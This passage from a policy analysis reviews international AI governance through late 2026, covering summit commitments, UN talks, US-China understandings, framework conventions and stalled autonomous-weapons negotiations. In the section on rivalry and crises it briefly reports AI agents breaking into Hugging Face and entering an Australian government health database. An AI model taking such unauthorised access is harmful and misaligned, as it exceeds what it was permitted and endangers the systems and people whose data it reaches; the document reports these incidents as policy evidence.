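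Ryan's alternative could take years, however, and agreement among a few countries may be enough to begin with. ICT4Peace reports that Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said at the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's report that the key is to get "enough influential stakeholders pulling in the same direction", and he named China and the United States. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate. Roberts and colleagues' point that AI development is concentrated also supports starting with a few countries, though by the threefold estimate the concentration may last only a few years.

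The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to both sides. France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992, and the treaty still did a great deal of good without them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts, but they needed other countries to sign. Mexico and other countries without the bomb used that need to get a promise to exchange peaceful nuclear technology written into Article IV, though they might have done better to ask for a budget to fund it.

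## What have governments agreed so far, and what do they refuse?

By early December 2026, governments had issued several statements about the dangers of advanced AI and opened new channels for discussing them. None of these legally binds a country to a limit on catastrophic AI harm. The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but it does not ban any specific AI systems and does not cover national defence.

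### What followed from Seoul

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for when a model's risks would be severe unless the developer reduced them. China attended but did not sign. Separately, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework with its own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

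Companies did more to act on these promises than governments did. Several published their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and California and New York later required large developers to publish theirs. But governments agreed on no shared thresholds in Paris, so each company still sets its own and can rewrite them. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even the summit's general statement.

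Newer promises by companies are not necessarily more exact. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British host of policy discussions, published ten principles for AI, with people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present. According to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, one principle is that humans must always be in control of the technology. An inspector would find this principle much harder to apply than a company's own threshold.

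### The agreements and their legal force

| Date | Parties | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work on shared thresholds for severe risks | Political commitment |
| May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Safety frameworks, with thresholds each company chooses | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Open to Council of Europe members and other countries | Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty, binding on countries that ratify it once it is in force |
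| July 2026 | Delegations from 163 countries | First session of the UN Global Dialogue | None, a forum for discussion |
| July 2026 | 29 countries | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization | Founds an organisation for cooperation |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Political commitment |
| September 2026 | More than 20 countries and the EU | Call for binding oversight of frontier models | Political commitment |
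| November 2026 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Spoken understanding |
| November 2026 | Members of a UN-backed weapons convention | More talks on autonomous weapons, until 2028 | Mandate to talk, no rules |
| November 2026 | UN and Barbados, as hosts | Bridgetown call for a framework to manage AI risks | Appeal to governments |
| By November 2026 | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Paris Call for AI Security | Political commitment |
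| Planned for November 2027 | G20 countries | "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | British proposal |

### The UN talks

Stauffacher wants governments to negotiate a treaty in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 people, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Guterres later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before.

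The forum would need a much stronger mandate to negotiate a treaty. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel that informs the forum has a three-year term. Its co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review and strengthen them only in 2027 or 2028. Any country can propose a General Assembly resolution before then, but these don't bind governments.

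Governments also don't all regard safety as the most urgent subject. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The number of leaders who mention AI is therefore a poor guide to how many would accept a limit. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

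The Security Council could act faster because it can bind every UN member without a treaty. In 2004 its resolution 1540 required all countries to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could, in principle, require every country to forbid using AI to design such weapons.

On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired it, argued that the subject belongs there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge that has harmful cyber, biological and chemical uses. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Since the United States has a veto, the Council cannot adopt a binding resolution for now.

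### Washington and Beijing

President Trump objects to global rules on principle. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to the American broadcaster VOA. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people must watch.

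A more substantial argument for the American position is that most UN members have no frontier developers, so they could vote for restrictions that would hardly affect them. A rule that nobody can verify might also restrain American companies while a rival ignored it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the American lead in AI is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. But that lead doesn't protect Americans from an accident in one of their own laboratories.

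The U.S. government is willing to negotiate directly with China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, to discuss risks and benefits. The next meeting was to take place by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the new communication channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital, the Chinese government might call within an hour or decide that the matter was too small to report. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if both governments chose to use it.

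The other understanding concerns armed forces. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so other governments have only Bessent's summary and no agreed text to hold either leader to. Under his wording, a drone strike that starts a war might not count as a "major" operation, and an officer who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds is arguably "involved".

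Xi and President Biden had already reached a narrower but firmer understanding in November 2024. They affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, though it was not a treaty either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the Shenzhen principle because commanders under pressure might come to rely on machines. But he said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help negotiators decide which operations count as major.

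China is friendlier to international institutions. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported UN discussions about an international body for AI. China is also setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a proposed headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the founding agreement and that Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation.

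Beijing nevertheless rejects a slowdown. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, attributes this to history. He said China missed the industrial revolution, then endured more than a century of humiliation, and has "absolutely no intention" of missing the next one. This is an outsider's interpretation. Beijing also has a practical reason to distrust calls for a pause. The United States restricts its access to advanced chips, so a pause now could keep China in second place.

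The United States has also recruited partners on its own terms. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the summer. It also signed a joint statement with 34 other countries supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Both powers have found it fairly easy to attract countries for trade and technology, but neither has used its group to agree on limits for dangerous models.

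### What middle powers want

Countries that cannot match the two leaders mostly want a say in the rules, but they disagree about what those rules should do. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly in September that countries should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) calls this a proposal, though Balakrishnan did not offer a draft or announce negotiations. Balakrishnan also suggested that AI might need an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union or the International Atomic Energy Agency.

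Balakrishnan named three dangers: loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. The first two fit a short list of shared limits, but addressing disruption would extend the list to employment and elections, which each country would otherwise handle itself. He thinks it is too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He prefers rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems can do.

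Finland and Norway want governments to oversee frontier models instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves. More than 20 countries and the EU signed their declaration in September. It calls for binding oversight but is not itself binding. The Paris Call for AI Security is also non-binding. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, French President Emmanuel Macron wants companies to accept the Call's principles as a condition of access to markets. A market as large as the EU could use that condition to put pressure on companies without a treaty, if the principles were precise enough for a regulator to apply.

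Macron was addressing a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Accounts of what Guterres asked for there differ slightly. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop a framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, he calls on them to "begin discussions", which a government could do by joining talks, without agreeing to a framework.

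The organisers did not intend to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres did not assume one model would suit every country. He wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents. His proposals resemble Stauffacher's voluntary technical layer without the binding core, although independent oversight could become firmer if governments gave the overseers real powers.

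Much of the summit was about countries that lack the means to protect themselves. According to UN figures cited by Mediafax, rich countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit's declaration names no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to make it a condition of purchase that buyers can switch off an AI system. She can demand this without a treaty, though a large company may not agree for such a small market.

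The newest plan comes from Britain, which will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The British government listed four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office sets out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
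- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The aim about stepping in is closest to a shared limit on loss of control. Reporting and independent checks would support such a limit but not set one, and the last aim is too broad to enforce. The AI Security Institute, Britain's official testing body, plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those might supply some of what is missing.

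Burnham acted partly on a letter from the institute. He read a passage of it aloud, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, the institute says that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far this will go is highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also finds that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

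The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives November 2027 as the date for signing the compact. Even if every leader signed, the result would probably be a political commitment, because the G20 works by consensus and its statements have no legal force. Its members, including the United States and China, endorsed general principles on AI in 2019, so a general text is quite plausible. An agreement that lets foreign experts inspect an American or Chinese developer would be a much greater achievement.

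### How a framework convention works

A framework convention could turn such general agreement into law in stages. Governments first adopt a treaty with shared aims, general duties such as exchanging information, and a regular conference of the members. They then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with specific obligations. Each country decides whether to ratify each protocol, so joining the first treaty does not commit a country to any particular limit.

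The ozone treaty began this way in March 1985, when countries adopted the Vienna Convention. It required them to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures but did not restrict any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which took effect in January 1989, set the limits. A country must belong to the convention to join the protocol, but only the protocol's members decide how to apply it.

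Climate negotiators used the same method with less success. The United States ratified the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions from richer countries. So a framework can keep a reluctant major power in the talks without getting it to accept binding limits.

For AI, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes general aims for sharing benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions. Possible protocols would cover access, manipulation, military AI and several other subjects. The first, on public safety, would sort AI into tiers:

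| Level of risk | International rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licensing under common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | Ban on development until sufficient safety measures exist |

The lowest tier gives countries some discretion, and the highest contains something like a red line. The middle tiers would require much more cooperation than Stauffacher wants. Countries could begin with a short protocol that bans a few extreme dangers and leave the middle tiers for later, but they would still need common tests to decide which systems the ban covers.

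Separate protocols are useful for a shared list because a dispute over jobs or elections need not delay a rule on engineered viruses, and a core group can adopt a protocol before everyone else is ready. The proposal recommends starting with such a group but expects the safety protocol to apply universally eventually.

Letting countries choose which protocols to join can also leave the safety protocol without the countries that matter. Suppose 150 countries join the convention, 110 join a protocol on access to computing power, and 30 join one on dangerous models. The limits would cover most frontier developers if those 30 included the United States and China, but very few if they included neither. Negotiators could discourage countries from taking the benefits without the limits by opening the access protocol only to members of the safety protocol. That would give poorer countries a reason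 to join but would do little to persuade the United States and China, which already have plenty of computing power.

International limits can also take effect too slowly. The ozone limits came into force almost four years after countries adopted the general convention. A compute threshold that took as long could be badly out of date by the time it applied, unless members could adjust it quickly.

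### The setback on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons show how a framework can stall. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols on particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In Goldberg's interview, Renata Dwan traces the talks to a 2013 report in which a UN human rights expert raised the question of machines that choose their own targets. Discussions under the convention started the following year.

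In November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's members begin negotiating rules. The proposal failed. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists blamed the United States as well, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

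Members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, though Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that others might view it less favorably. Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, while the countries developing these weapons want fewer restrictions.

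Most governments would go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations on autonomous weapons. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as countries did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but it still reduced the use and sale of mines. That method would work less well for dangers such as engineered viruses, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful country.

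An AI framework should therefore let willing countries open negotiations on a protocol without everyone's consent. Otherwise, a single government could stop the first binding limit before anyone had drafted it.

The setback is weaker evidence about the rest of the shared list. Armies openly want autonomous weapons because they expect to use them, but no government openly wants engineered viruses or AI systems that escape control. Accepting a limit on those would not mean giving up a weapon it admits to wanting, though it might mean developing AI more slowly, accepting inspections, or stopping secret work.

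### Rivalry or the lack of a crisis

Rivalry is one explanation for why so many governments are worried but have not adopted binding rules. The United States and China each fear that a limit would help the other, and each controls technology that the other can't fully inspect. Consistent with this explanation, on 16 November, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition did not affect the agreement on military decisions, but the agreement did not require either country to slow its development of AI.

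The other explanation is that nothing bad enough has happened. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

Events since March have tested this idea a little. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that another OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. In November a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. Governments responded with a Security Council meeting, a channel for incidents and plans for a compact, but they set no binding limits.

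These incidents may well have been too small to lead to a treaty, as Chatham House's supporters could argue. But nobody has specified in advance how large a crisis would have to be. If every incident that doesn't lead to a treaty is too small by definition, no evidence could count against their explanation.

Rivals may be able to agree after a bad enough scare, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct communication link and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests. They were still rivals, but both leaders had seen what their rivalry could lead to. Most of the banned tests could also be detected from a distance, unlike secret AI training.

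But a crisis does not always have this effect. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet countries did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. An AI disaster could even increase rivalry if one power blamed the other's model.

Rivalry is the best explanation for why the United States and China refuse particular limits. It doesn't fully explain why the 20 or so countries that want binding oversight haven't signed a treaty among themselves, since neither power can stop them. They probably haven't because such a treaty would cover few frontier developers and many governments have more immediate worries. A crisis might change those priorities, but governments would still lack a way to check compliance.

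Waiting for a crisis before agreeing on a shared limit on catastrophic harm is a particularly bad strategy, because the crisis might be the irreversible harm that the limit was meant to prevent. A framework convention would at least leave governments somewhat prepared. Countries adopted the Vienna Convention two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, so they already had a treaty to which they could add limits.

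### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline that the Global Call for AI Red Lines set for an enforceable agreement. With less than a month left, no forum has a mandate to negotiate one, and the two countries with the most frontier developers have not agreed to start talks.

G20 leaders in Miami could still endorse general language on human control. Someone could claim that, or the understanding in Shenzhen, as a partial success, but neither would meet the Call's demand for enforcement.

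The next opportunities are the Global Dialogue's session in May 2027 and the Manchester summit that November. The year Guterres gave governments in Bridgetown also ends at about the time of the summit. Even if leaders adopted a framework convention in Manchester and then moved as quickly as the ozone negotiators did, its first binding limits would take effect around September 2031.
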